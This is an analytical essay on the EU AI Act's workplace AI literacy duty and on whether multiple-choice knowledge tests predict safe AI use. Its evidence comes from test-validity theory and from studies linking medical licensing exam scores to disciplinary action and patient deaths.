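# Knowledge tests as evidence of safe AI deployment, and what they mean for AI literacy mandates

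## What the AI literacy duty requires, and why it invites exams

AI literacy is the ability to work with artificial intelligence while understanding roughly what it does, where it goes wrong and whom it can hurt. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required organisations to build the AI literacy of the people who operate AI systems for them. According to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from a European think tank, no other jurisdiction has a binding duty that covers the whole economy. The United States promotes AI literacy through schools and apprenticeships but does not require employers to take part, and China has begun with lessons for schoolchildren.

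An organisation under such a duty needs evidence of its efforts, and a knowledge test is about the easiest kind to produce. A knowledge test is an exam on what a person knows, usually in multiple-choice form, and those who pass commonly get a certificate. People can easily take the certificate to mean that its holder uses AI safely, when it only records how she did on the exam. Safe use depends on what she does months later, when the AI gives a plausible wrong answer and she has a queue of work waiting. Whether exam results are good evidence of that later behaviour is an empirical question, and much of the case for literacy exams depends on it.

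### Article 4 before and after July 2026

The AI Act sorts the organisations it covers by role. Providers develop AI systems and market them under their own name. Deployers use an AI system under their own authority for anything other than private purposes, so a shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot is a deployer. This definition covers many businesses. Eurostat figures cited by Interface show that 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among large enterprises the share was 55%.

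From 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the Act required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI systems on their behalf, such as contractors. The Act did not define "sufficient". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this general duty from companies. Its service desk for the Act said that the Commission and the member states would foster AI literacy "instead of enforcing unspecified obligations on operators", and that deployers of high-risk systems would keep their training obligations.

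The Parliament and the Council instead kept a duty on companies but weakened it, through an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the old and new wording together. Organisations must now take "measures to support the development of AI literacy", but under a new sentence they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They must still take account of what their people already know, the context in which they will use the system, and whom they will use it on. The Commission must also publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

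Recital 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus, gives the reasons. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every kind of organisation, and data indicated an extra compliance burden, especially for smaller firms. The recital adds that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of obligations and sanctions.

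The change from "ensure" to "support" matters a lot for exams. A duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy implies that someone could, in principle, check whether a given employee had reached it. But an employer can apparently fulfil a duty to support literacy by taking action, even if some of its staff learn very little.

Article 3(56), which the omnibus did not touch, applies the term AI literacy to providers, to deployers and to the people whom AI affects. It means the "skills, knowledge and understanding" they need to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition includes skills as well as knowledge, and a multiple-choice exam is a poor way to measure skills. It also does not contain the word "safe". Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, the German regulator's guidance page, adds that word when it restates the definition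 as the ability to deploy AI systems in an "informed, responsible and safe manner". This is a natural reading, and probably what most people hope a literate workforce will do, but it assumes the link between knowing and acting that a literacy exam would need to establish.

### What regulators say about certificates, measurement and records

No official reading of Article 4 requires an exam. In 2025, under the stricter wording, the Commission published questions and answers on the duty. It states that Article 4 creates no obligation to measure employees' knowledge of AI, and that organisations need no certificate but can keep an internal record of training and other guidance. The law firm Sidley reproduces the answers in *AI Literacy*, and AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, gives the same answers on its page *Article 4*.

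The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reached the same position under the amended text. It says compliance does not require standardised training, certification of the measures taken, an AI officer, or regular advance checks by the authorities. It does recommend that organisations record the type, content and duration of each measure and who took part. It also recommends that they evaluate their measures and offer refresher training when systems or uses change.

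In 2025 the Commission asked employers to tailor AI training to their organisation. According to Sidley's copy of the answers, an employer should first make sure its people have a general understanding of AI and know which systems the organisation uses. It should then consider whether it is a provider or a deployer and how risky its systems are, and base its training on that analysis. Staff who write advertising text with ChatGPT should be told about hallucination, the tendency of such systems to state false things fluently. Someone who checks the output of another system needs skills specific to that system. Even a degree in AI development is not automatically enough, since the holder may know little about the legal and ethical issues or the particular tool.

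A single exam for the whole workforce fits these requirements poorly. The European Commission keeps a public repository of more than 40 literacy initiatives, but an employer that replicates them gains no automatic presumption of compliance, according to the Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*.

### The stricter duty for high-risk systems

The Act sets a second, stricter set of rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk because they can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples on the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, include software that scores exams, scores people for credit or sorts CVs for recruitment.

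For these systems the Act requires human oversight: people with the job of monitoring the system, interpreting its output and overriding or stopping it where necessary. Article 14 addresses the provider, who must supply the system in a form that makes this work possible. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

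- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide against using the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Unlike Article 4, it makes the individual's competence a requirement. An employer that assigns oversight to an incompetent person does not meet this requirement, even if its literacy programme was generous. Still, the article prescribes no exam or other method for establishing competence, and no exam could test for authority and support,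 because the employer provides them.

None of this applies yet. The omnibus kept both articles but postponed their starting dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product legislation. Systems on the market before the new date come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using an older recruitment tool for years without Article 26 applying to it, but Article 4 already applies to that employer.

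### Why exams spread anyway

The most obvious reason for an employer to set an exam that no authority demands is to have proof of compliance. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly where harm results, and recommends keeping records so that organisations can prove their compliance at any time. According to the Commission's 2025 answers, in Sidley's copy, national authorities can impose penalties, and a penalty is more likely where there is proof that an incident came from a lack of appropriate training. Someone who suffers harm may also sue under national law, though the AI Act creates no right to compensation.

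A compliance officer who reads this will expect a regulator or a judge to ask, after an incident, what the organisation did beforehand. An attendance list is weak evidence, because people can attend a webinar while reading their email. A dated pass mark next to each employee's name looks much better and costs little more. The 2026 amendment arguably strengthens the temptation to use exams. Employers no longer have to worry about whether their staff reached a sufficient level, but they still have to show that they took measures, and they can do that as well with an easy exam as with a hard one.

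Procurement also encourages exams. The duty covers contractors and service providers who operate AI on a client's behalf, and the Commission's view was that they need the same skills for a task as employees would. A client can rarely watch a contractor's staff at work before signing, but it can ask for certificates in the tender documents, and bidders who have them will welcome the request.

The market for training also encourages exams. Demand looks solid. Interface cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 77% of firms planned to train employees to work alongside AI. A company that sells courses can add a short quiz and a certificate at little extra cost, and the buyer gets a document to keep on file. These incentives don't show how many employers actually set exams.

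Governments issue credentials too. The United Kingdom has a programme with Google, Microsoft and IBM to train 10 million workers by 2030. In Interface's account, a free online hub offers short courses developed by industry, and people who complete them earn a government-backed digital badge meant to show any employer that they are competent. The courses are checked against a benchmark from Skills England, a public body, that covers technical, non-technical and responsible-use skills, but on this description the badge shows only that its holder completed a course. That is weaker evidence than a pass in an independent exam and much weaker than a demonstration of competent work. Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026) reported in November that work had begun on a similar EU credential, an AI literacy certificate for successful 15-year-olds, planned for the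 next school year.

All of these are certificates, not licences. A licence is a legal condition of doing the work. A certificate shows that its holder met some standard, but the law lets people do the work without one. The distinction matters when someone defends AI exams by pointing to medicine. Doctors must pass exams and complete years of supervised training before they can be licensed to practise, whereas nothing in Article 4 bars an employee who fails an AI literacy test from using a chatbot. Interface itself advises against introducing an AI literacy certificate yet, for fear of box-ticking.

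### A recruiter and a ranked list

Safe practice means what people and organisations do with AI to prevent harm: choosing suitable uses, checking output, protecting data, and escalating or overriding when something is wrong. For example, suppose a retail chain advertises for a store manager and receives 400 applications. An AI system ranks the applicants from their CVs, and a recruiter has to produce a shortlist of fifteen.

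For the recruiter, safe practice comes down to things like these:

- She uses the ranking only for the kinds of vacancy that the provider's instructions cover.
- She reads some applications herself, including several from far down the list, before she trusts the order.
- When a candidate with ten years of relevant experience turns up in 212th place, she finds out why. Perhaps the system misread a foreign qualification.
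- She moves that candidate up, or sets the ranking aside, and notes her reasons.
- She does not paste CVs into some other chatbot that her employer has not approved.
- If everyone with a career break seems to land in the bottom half, she reports it to a person who can suspend the system.

A knowledge test could cover the background to most of this, but she could answer a question on automation bias correctly and then still invite the top fifteen.

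Much of the arrangement's safety is outside her control in any case. The employer decides whether to rank applicants by machine, and for which jobs. It also decides who oversees the system and whether that person may overrule it without asking a manager. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 will turn several such choices into legal duties. According to the text in Osborne Clarke, the employer must follow the instructions for use, ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend the system and alert the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them.

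The employer also decides how much time the recruiter has. If it gives her four hours for the 400 applications, she has 36 seconds for each, and she will rely on the ranking however well she did in the exam.

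## How to tell whether a test predicts conduct

Suppose the recruiter who has 36 seconds per application scored 26 out of 30 on an AI literacy exam. Her employer has to make several assumptions to conclude from this score that she will oversee the ranking tool safely, each of which can fail for different reasons.

### From a score to a decision

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, set out a way of examining this kind of reasoning. On this approach, no test is valid or invalid in itself. What needs support is a particular conclusion that someone draws from the scores, and that conclusion stands at the end of a chain of inferences. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for medical educators, describe four links. For the recruiter they look like this:

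1. Scoring leads from her answers to the mark of 26. The employer assumes that the answer key is right and that she answered the questions herself.
2. Generalisation leads from that mark to how she would do on other questions about the same material. The employer assumes that thirty questions are enough and that they cover the material fairly.
3. Extrapolation leads from the exam to her job. The employer assumes that people who answer such questions well also handle real rankings well.
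4. The decision is to let her oversee the tool. The employer assumes that this is a sensible thing to do with someone who performs at that level.

*Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, a handbook chapter by Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), reports that professional exam bodies find scoring and generalisation much easier to support than the other two links. These bodies study what the work involves, standardise the exam conditions and set papers long enough to cover the field. A workplace literacy quiz may already fail at scoring, because an employee who takes it at her desk can put the questions to a chatbot. The chapter says a licensing exam result would be meaningless if a layperson could pass by looking up the answers with no time limit.

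Even a well-run exam's results are hard to extrapolate to conduct at work. A recruiter answering a question on automation bias knows that there is a problem to find and that one of the four answers is right. When she reviews a real ranking, nothing draws her attention to the candidate in 212th place. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, similarly note that someone can know that AI models hallucinate and still miss a hallucination in her own work under time pressure.

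They have an interest in saying so, since they work for an institute that is developing a commercial test in which candidates do work tasks with a live AI assistant. But they also apply Kane's chain to their own test and find gaps in the evidence. Simulations give some support for how the test is scored and where its passing standard is set. The only evidence for extrapolation so far is that the tasks are drawn from descriptions of real work, and they still need to compare test results with supervisors' judgements.

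Failing a test is usually better evidence of a problem than passing is of safety. If the recruiter cannot identify automation bias when a question asks about it directly, she will probably not recognise it in a ranking either, unless she failed because she is bad at exams or struggles with the language. If she can identify it, she may still lack the time, courage or authority to act. Yet the certificate that employers keep on file records a pass, which is the weaker evidence.

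### Where a knowledge test sits

It also helps to ask what kind of performance a test observes. *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (Miller, 1990) arranges doctors' competence in four levels, which teachers usually draw as a pyramid: knows, knows how, shows how and does. *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019) matches exam formats to the lower levels. *Work based assessment* (Norcini, 2003) explains that the top level concerns what happens in a doctor's normal practice rather than in an artificial test.

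| Level | How medicine assesses it | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Written exams and ordinary multiple-choice questions | She picks the right definition of automation bias |
| Knows how | Essays, problem-solving exercises, extended multiple-choice questions | She reads about a suspicious ranking and explains what to check |
| Shows how | Exercises with actors who play patients in a standardised way | She works through a ranking with known errors while an examiner marks her |
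| Does | Information about performance in normal practice | She catches errors in real rankings over several months |

The usual multiple-choice knowledge test is at the bottom level. Good scenario questions can raise it to the second, but no written test requires the recruiter to correct an actual ranking. The higher the level tested, the less the test's users have to assume at the extrapolation link. They still have to assume something at "shows how", because people being tested know they are being watched and may well suspect a trap.

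Educators have begun to apply these levels to AI. *A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education* uses them instead of UNESCO's three-stage progression (understand, apply, create), partly because they separate simulated performance from real clinical practice. According to *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016), Miller held that no single method could assess all of medical practice. That is a reason to add practical assessment to a written exam, but not necessarily to drop the exam.

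### Measuring prediction

The most direct check on extrapolation is to follow people after the exam. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) defines predictive validity as the correlation between test scores and an outcome. For an AI literacy exam, the outcome might be supervisors' ratings or the number of AI errors a person let through. The correlation, r, ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation in the outcome associated with variation in the scores. At r = 0.20, that share is 4%.

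Some specialists deny that every exam needs evidence that it predicts conduct. The National Academies' *Testing Teacher Candidates* (2001) describes a dispute over licensing tests for American teachers, in which Jaeger and others argued that predictive evidence does not suit the claims made for those tests. Their argument holds for an exam used only to show what people know. But an employer that presents the certificate as evidence of safe AI use is predicting conduct, and a regulator can reasonably ask for data to support that prediction.

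Kane has a different reservation. According to Margolis and colleagues, he gives correlational studies little weight because the outcome measure then needs its own validity argument. This is a problem for AI incidents because a team that reports every AI error it finds will look worse on paper than a team that hides its errors. An exam that predicts reported errors may therefore be predicting how honestly teams report them, rather than how many they make.

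Even with a sensible outcome measure, the correlation researchers observe usually understates the true correlation. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traces the two standard corrections for this back to 1903 and 1904.

One correction deals with noise in the outcome measure. If two supervisors rate the same staff and often disagree, no exam can predict either set of ratings very closely. Reliability, written r_yy, is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people. To estimate the correlation with a noise-free outcome, researchers calculate

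r / √r_yy

Dividing an observed correlation of 0.20 by the square root of a reliability of 0.6 gives 0.20 / 0.775 = 0.26. The formula corrects only for random noise, so it does not correct for the bias of a supervisor who consistently favours people who talk well about AI.

The other correction is for range restriction. Researchers can often follow only the people who passed, whose scores vary less than those of everyone who took the exam, and this makes any relationship harder to detect. In a simulation by Zimmermann and colleagues, 1,000 applicants are ranked by the sum of their test score and school grades, and the top 200 are admitted. The test correlates 0.57 with later success among all applicants, but only 0.37 among those admitted. Most of the drop comes from range restriction, and a small part arises because anyone admitted with a poor test score must have had good grades.

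Let U be the standard deviation of scores in the unrestricted group divided by the standard deviation in the restricted one. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) If people were selected directly on the test, the corrected correlation is

rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

With r = 0.20 and U = 1.5, this gives 0.30 / √1.05 = 0.29. Researchers who apply both corrections usually correct for reliability first. Together, the two corrections raise the observed correlation from 0.20 to 0.37 and the share of variation explained from 4% to 14%, without any new data.

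### When the corrections are disputed

This sort of increase makes people suspicious. The psychologist Cyril Burt, whom Zimmermann and colleagues quote, called it "armchair magnification". The range restriction formula extends the pattern among people who passed to people whom nobody observed. It assumes that the relationship follows the same straight line at all lower scores, with the same scatter around it.

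Zimmermann and colleagues nevertheless recommend correcting the correlation, since the corrected figure tends to be less biased than the raw one even when the assumptions do not fully hold. They also cite a study of learner drivers in which researchers let people who had failed the theory test take the practical test anyway. The researchers could then hide those people's practical results, estimate the full correlation with a statistical method that fills in missing data, and compare the estimate with the actual correlation. The method performed well.

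A bigger dispute concerns the size of U. When an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, U is 1.67 and the correction is large. But many studies give a new test to current employees whom the employer chose another way, perhaps by interview. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the spread of test scores then hardly shrinks, so the correction should generally be under 10%. Earlier reviews had applied large values of U from one kind of study to all studies. Undoing this, together with other revisions, lowered the average validity of many hiring methods by 0.10 to 0.20.

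Sackett and colleagues advised against any correction for range restriction in studies of existing employees unless a credible value of U is available. A published reply, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, calls this a "sensational recommendation" and notes that the revised averages depend on the assumption that most of the underlying studies were of existing employees. By contrast, Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, calls the use of corrected validities for selection "a dubious practice". A cautious reader can insist on seeing both the raw and corrected correlations, along with the values of r_yy and U and their sources.

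Range restriction should be a smaller problem for AI literacy exams than for medical licensing exams. People who fail a licensing exam never practise, so, as Margolis and colleagues point out, nobody can compare their work with that of people who passed. Staff who fail a voluntary AI certificate can keep using AI, so their employer could follow everyone and would not need to correct for range restriction. Even if 90% of staff pass and researchers follow only those, U (the standard deviation of all scores divided by that of passing scores) is about 1.2 for bell-shaped scores, and the correction raises a correlation of 0.20 to no more than 0.24.

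### When serious incidents are rare

Both corrections are best suited to an outcome that varies by degree, such as a rating. Correlations with serious incidents are hard to interpret because an incident either happens or does not, and most workers never cause one.

Suppose 10,000 workers who use AI sit an exam and 10% fail. Later, 2% of all 10,000 cause one serious incident each, and those who failed are twice as likely to do so as those who passed. The 9,000 who passed then cause about 164 incidents, a rate of 1.8%, and the 1,000 who failed cause about 36, a rate of 3.6%.

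People who fail the test are twice as likely to cause an incident, which a safety manager would want to know. But the correlation between failing and causing an incident is only about 0.04, which most people would read as no relationship at all. It is so low because incidents are rare and few people fail. Even if the people who failed had caused all 200 incidents, the correlation would reach only 0.43. Researchers studying rare outcomes therefore need to report the risks themselves as well as a correlation. Studies of discipline among doctors often report how many times more likely one group is to be disciplined than another.

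The doubled risk can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose the employer replaces everyone who failed with people who pass and who are as safe as the existing passers. Incidents fall by 9%, from 200 to about 182. Most remain because people who pass cause most of them. The employer has excluded 1,000 people, about 96% of whom would never have caused an incident, which is about 55 people excluded for each incident avoided.

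Whether excluding 55 people is justified depends on how serious the incident is. It may be justified to prevent a fatal drug dose, particularly if those people can do other work, but it would be absurd to exclude them to prevent an embarrassing advertisement.

A single employer could hardly detect such a relationship in its own records. A firm with 500 workers would expect ten incidents, about two of them among the fifty people who failed the exam. If the exam predicted nothing, the firm would expect one incident in that group. Evidence therefore has to come from very large groups or from a more frequent outcome, such as workers accepting AI errors, which is easier to count but further from the harm that people care about.

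### Predicting incidents and preventing them

The figure of 18 avoided incidents depends on replacing the people who fail. An employer with an AI literacy programme is more likely to tell them to reread the material and resit the exam. The employer is then relying on the claim that introducing an exam requirement reduces the number of incidents, which is different from the claim that scores predict which people cause them. The pass mark can be in the wrong place even if both claims are true.

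People confuse these claims partly because testing specialists have used "validity" to mean both what a score means and the case for using it. Cizek criticizes this in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, and considers the two concerns incompatible.

A test can predict well and still do little good. Cook and Hatala cite the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. It is highly reliable and strongly associated with the disease, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening. Many men without cancer have raised PSA levels, which leads to anxiety and needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not improve the outcome.

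With exams, the main reason for the gap between prediction and effect is confounding: something else produces both the good score and the good conduct. General ability is an obvious candidate. In an earlier review that Sackett and colleagues cite, scores on job knowledge tests correlated 0.48 with cognitive ability. A quick learner may do well in the exam and also notice odd output, even if the exam material didn't help her notice it. Diligence can also affect both, because someone who reads the course notes properly probably also opens the CVs. A company that pays for good training may also give its staff enough time to check the AI's work, so its exam scores and its safety record will both look good.

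Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 workers in the earlier example are careful and 2,000 are careless. Only 200 of the careful workers fail the exam, but 800 of the careless ones do. The careful workers cause 116 incidents and the careless ones 84, and within each group, passing makes no difference to the risk. People who fail are still about twice as likely to cause an incident as people who pass. If the employer replaces those who fail with people like those who passed, the total still falls to about 182 incidents. But if it coaches them until they pass, all 10,000 workers will have certificates and there will still be 200 incidents.

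Coaching also spoils the exam as a predictor of conduct. A fail used to be a fair sign that someone was careless, but after coaching everyone passes, so the employer loses even that information.

Researchers can try to adjust for confounders by, for example, comparing people who do the same job in the same kind of workplace. Margolis and colleagues call such adjustments possible but far from perfect. Better evidence about effects comes from assigning the exam requirement at random, or from comparing similar people before and after a rule changes, as some studies of exam requirements have done. An employer choosing between two job applicants can worry less about confounders, because a score that reflects diligence still helps it hire the more diligent person. But a law that makes every employer test its existing staff works only if the exam requirement itself improves conduct.

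Exam bodies usually set the pass mark by expert judgement. In one common method, which Peh and colleagues describe, judges estimate the chance that a barely competent candidate would get each question right, and the pass mark is the sum of their average estimates. If the average for a thirty-question exam is 0.7, the pass mark is 21. This method uses no data on incidents. Scores may well predict conduct along the whole scale with no sharp change between 20 and 21. A higher pass mark then excludes more people who would have done no harm, and a lower one admits more people who will do harm, so the choice depends on how bad each mistake is.

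Margolis and colleagues note that allowing resits raises the number of people who pass without being competent. Someone with a 30% chance of passing on each attempt has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts.

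## Medical exam scores, discipline and patient outcomes

Medicine offers the best evidence on whether a written exam predicts how people work, because doctors sit long, supervised exams, and medical boards and hospitals record what happens in the following years. Some studies compare exam scores only with other exam scores. According to *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, a systematic review, several studies found that people who do well in medical school exams also do well in licensing exams. Other studies compare scores with disciplinary action and patients' deaths, which is closer to what an employer wants to know about an AI literacy certificate.

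Most of the American data come from licensing exams and specialty board exams. To get a licence, doctors must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three Steps. Step 1 covers biomedical science, Step 2 CK covers clinical knowledge, and Step 3 comes last, before a doctor may work unsupervised. Many doctors then seek certification from a specialty board, such as the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which sets its own exams.

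### Discipline by medical boards

In *Exploring the Relationships Between USMLE Performance and Disciplinary Action in Practice*, Cuddy, Young and colleagues (2017) asked whether state medical boards discipline low scorers more often. They found that a Step 2 CK score one standard deviation higher was associated with 25% lower odds of discipline, which for an event this rare means almost the same reduction in risk. The absolute difference is small. Boards had disciplined about 13 in every 1,000 of these doctors, and with scores one standard deviation higher, the figure would be about 10.

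Step 2 CK scores, which measure knowledge of how to treat patients, predicted discipline. Adding Step 1 scores, which measure knowledge of the underlying science, did not improve the prediction. The comparison with AI exams is only an analogy, but if it holds, questions on how to handle doubtful output should predict more than questions on how neural networks learn.

Studies of other exams point in the same direction. *An Examination of the Associations Among USMLE Step 3 Scores* (2022) covers the last part of the American licensing exam. A 2018 study by the American Board of Internal Medicine covers the exam that internists must pass every ten years to stay certified. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) links poor performance in British postgraduate exams to sanctions by the General Medical Council. *Do Canadian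 Medical Licensing Exam Scores Correlate with Physicians' Future Performance* (2024) compares exam scores with complaints against family doctors in Alberta.

| Study | Exam and doctors | Outcome measure | Main controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuddy and colleagues | Step 2 CK; 164,725 graduates of US medical schools | Any action by a state board | Step 1 scores and other factors | 25% lower odds per standard deviation |
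| Step 3 study | Step 3; 275,392 board-certified doctors | Any action by a state board | Other Step scores, specialty, jurisdiction | 23% lower odds per standard deviation |
| ABIM, 2018 | Recertification exam; about 48,000 general internists | Time until a board acts | Training, age, sex, region, strictness of the state board | 2.09 times the risk for those who did not pass within ten years |
| Wakeford and colleagues | Five British exams; 17,365 to 37,358 doctors in each | Sanctions, from a warning to removal from the register | Separate analyses by sex, ethnicity and place of qualification | About 12 times the risk at the 2.5th percentile as at the 97.5th |
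| Canadian study | Written licensing exam; 539 family doctors | A complaint that the regulator did not dismiss | Sex, workload, location, years registered and others | 0.6% lower odds per point |

The British figure looks enormous partly because the study compares the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which are almost four standard deviations apart. If the twelvefold difference is spread evenly over that distance, the odds fall by about 47% per standard deviation, still nearly twice the American figure. Range restriction probably explains some of the remaining gap. The American samples included only doctors who had passed the licensing exams, whereas British doctors take their exams after joining the register, so those who fail at the first attempt stay in the data.

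Wakeford and colleagues found that the risk of sanctions fell as marks rose, across the whole range of marks. In ABIM's study, discipline also became steadily rarer from the lowest of six score bands to the highest. This gradient makes it hard to attribute the results to a few very weak candidates. It also means there is no natural place in the data to set a pass mark.

ABIM's study also found that medical boards disciplined internists about equally often whether their state required a lot of continuing education or a little. The study used each state's requirement, not the hours each doctor spent, so this is weak evidence against training. Still, it should worry a regulator who is inclined to let a log of training hours replace a test in AI literacy rules.

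Two findings by ABIM's researchers make it less likely that doctors who pass the recertification exam on time are disciplined less often simply because they are more conscientious. Internists who took the exam and failed were disciplined by medical boards about as often as those who never took it. The doubled risk of discipline also remained after the researchers adjusted for supervisors' ratings of each doctor's professionalism during training. These findings don't rule out the explanation, since a doctor who is drinking heavily may neglect both studying and patients.

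The Canadian study is much weaker than the others. Only 38 of its 539 doctors had a complaint that counted, and the researchers used those 38 cases to estimate the effects of eight predictors, with a looser significance threshold than usual (p < 0.1). They also report that a score 100 points lower raises the odds of a complaint by 60%, apparently by multiplying the 0.6% increase per point by 100. These increases compound, so the figure should be about 80%. With so few cases, neither figure is reliable, and the paper's phrase "compelling evidence" is too strong.

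### Knowledge or conduct

Medical boards discipline doctors for many reasons besides lack of knowledge. ABIM's researchers cite an earlier analysis of one large state in which negligence or incompetence was the largest category, at 34% of the causes of discipline. But most of the cases could count as lapses in professionalism, and it isn't obvious why a multiple-choice exam should predict those.

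Wakeford and colleagues suggest that the psychological processes behind mastering medicine resemble those behind good conduct and trustworthiness. If they are right, an exam score partly measures character and can predict misconduct even if the exam has no ethics questions. That would be another reason to doubt that coaching people through an exam improves their conduct.

In *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (2005), Papadakis and colleagues found that boards were more likely to discipline doctors who had behaved unprofessionally as students. They estimated a population attributable risk of 26%, which is the share of all disciplinary cases that would disappear if these doctors were disciplined at the same rate as everyone else, assuming that the earlier behavior really causes the later discipline.

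ABIM's 2018 study compares this figure with its own: an attributable risk of 35% for not having passed the recertification exam. The higher figure doesn't show that the exam is the better predictor, because attributable risk depends on how common a risk factor is as well as how strong it is. A weak but common factor can therefore have a higher attributable risk than a strong but rare one. Doctors also take the recertification exam ten years into their careers, whereas Papadakis and colleagues used behaviour that schools had observed before the doctors began to practise.

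An employer that has watched someone handle confidential files carelessly should therefore not let a good AI literacy score reassure it.

### Malpractice claims

Very little research connects exams with malpractice claims. ABIM's library lists more than 40 works, and about twenty of their titles concern discipline or action against a doctor's licence. Only one work, a 2008 study of orthopaedic surgeons by Kocher and colleagues, mentions malpractice in its title, and it concerns board certification rather than exam scores.

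*Malpractice Claims Against Family Physicians* (1999) raises the possibility that frequently sued doctors practise better medicine than doctors who are never sued. A panel examined medical records and found eight relevant errors among the never-sued doctors, but none in 17 records from the frequently sued ones. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers offered one possible explanation, which was that medical knowledge and interpersonal skill might be inversely related. If so, patients may well be quicker to sue more knowledgeable doctors because those doctors treat them less considerately.

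Malpractice claims are not purely random, though. Studdert, Bismark and Mello (2016), in *Prevalence and characteristics of physicians prone to malpractice claims*, found that 1% of American doctors accounted for 32% of paid claims over ten years. *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* says that doctors typically attribute a claim to bad luck, but cites earlier research that found doctors with several paid claims faced a higher risk of future claims than doctors with one. An exam might therefore predict some of this pattern, but it remains unclear whether any written exam does.

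### Deaths in hospital

Patient deaths are in one respect a better outcome measure than discipline, because they don't depend on anyone complaining. In 2018, Wakeford and colleagues knew of only one study that linked exam scores to patient outcomes. In that study, Norcini and colleagues (2014) followed graduates of foreign medical schools who had taken the USMLE, and found that a decade later, patients of those with lower scores had higher mortality.

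Norcini and a largely new team then studied 196,881 Pennsylvania hospital stays of patients with heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease or stroke, and the study appeared in print in 2024. More than 1,750 family physicians and general internists treated these patients, according to *New Study* (2023), the USMLE programme's own announcement. Patients whose doctor's average USMLE score was one standard deviation higher had 5.5% lower odds of dying in hospital.

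*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence. The researchers followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating inpatients, through 455,120 hospital stays covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. They compared doctors within the same hospital, so the result could not be explained only by better hospitals attracting doctors with higher exam scores. They also adjusted for patients' characteristics, doctors' years of experience and the calendar year.

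Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on ABIM's certification exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%) than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. They were also 9.3% less likely to be readmitted within a week of discharge.

On average, 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so an 8% reduction is about 2.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. At 30 days the relative difference is only 3.5%, but 8.8% of patients had died by then, so the absolute difference is still about 3 deaths per 1,000. The better scorers' patients apparently gained more than an extra week or two of life, although the 30-day estimate is imprecise and compatible with almost no difference.

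Gray and colleagues also looked at milestones, the ratings that supervisors give trainees at the end of residency, the years of hospital training after medical school. These ratings predicted none of the outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors were slightly more likely to die within a week, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

This result suggests that watching people work is not always a better way to assess them than an exam. The ratings may have predicted less because each training programme rates its own trainees, and one programme's "high" may be another's "medium", whereas everyone sits the same exam. The ratings do predict other things. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that doctors with better ratings for professionalism and communication got better reviews from their patients in their first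 year of independent work. Similarly, an employer could easily ask managers for a general impression of who uses AI well and then mistake the answers for a measure of who catches its errors.

### The case for written exams

Together, these studies make a serious case for written exams, and few other workplace assessments have comparable evidence behind them. The studies cover hundreds of thousands of doctors in three countries. The risk of discipline falls steadily as scores rise, and scores are somewhat related to patient survival, even among doctors in the same hospital.

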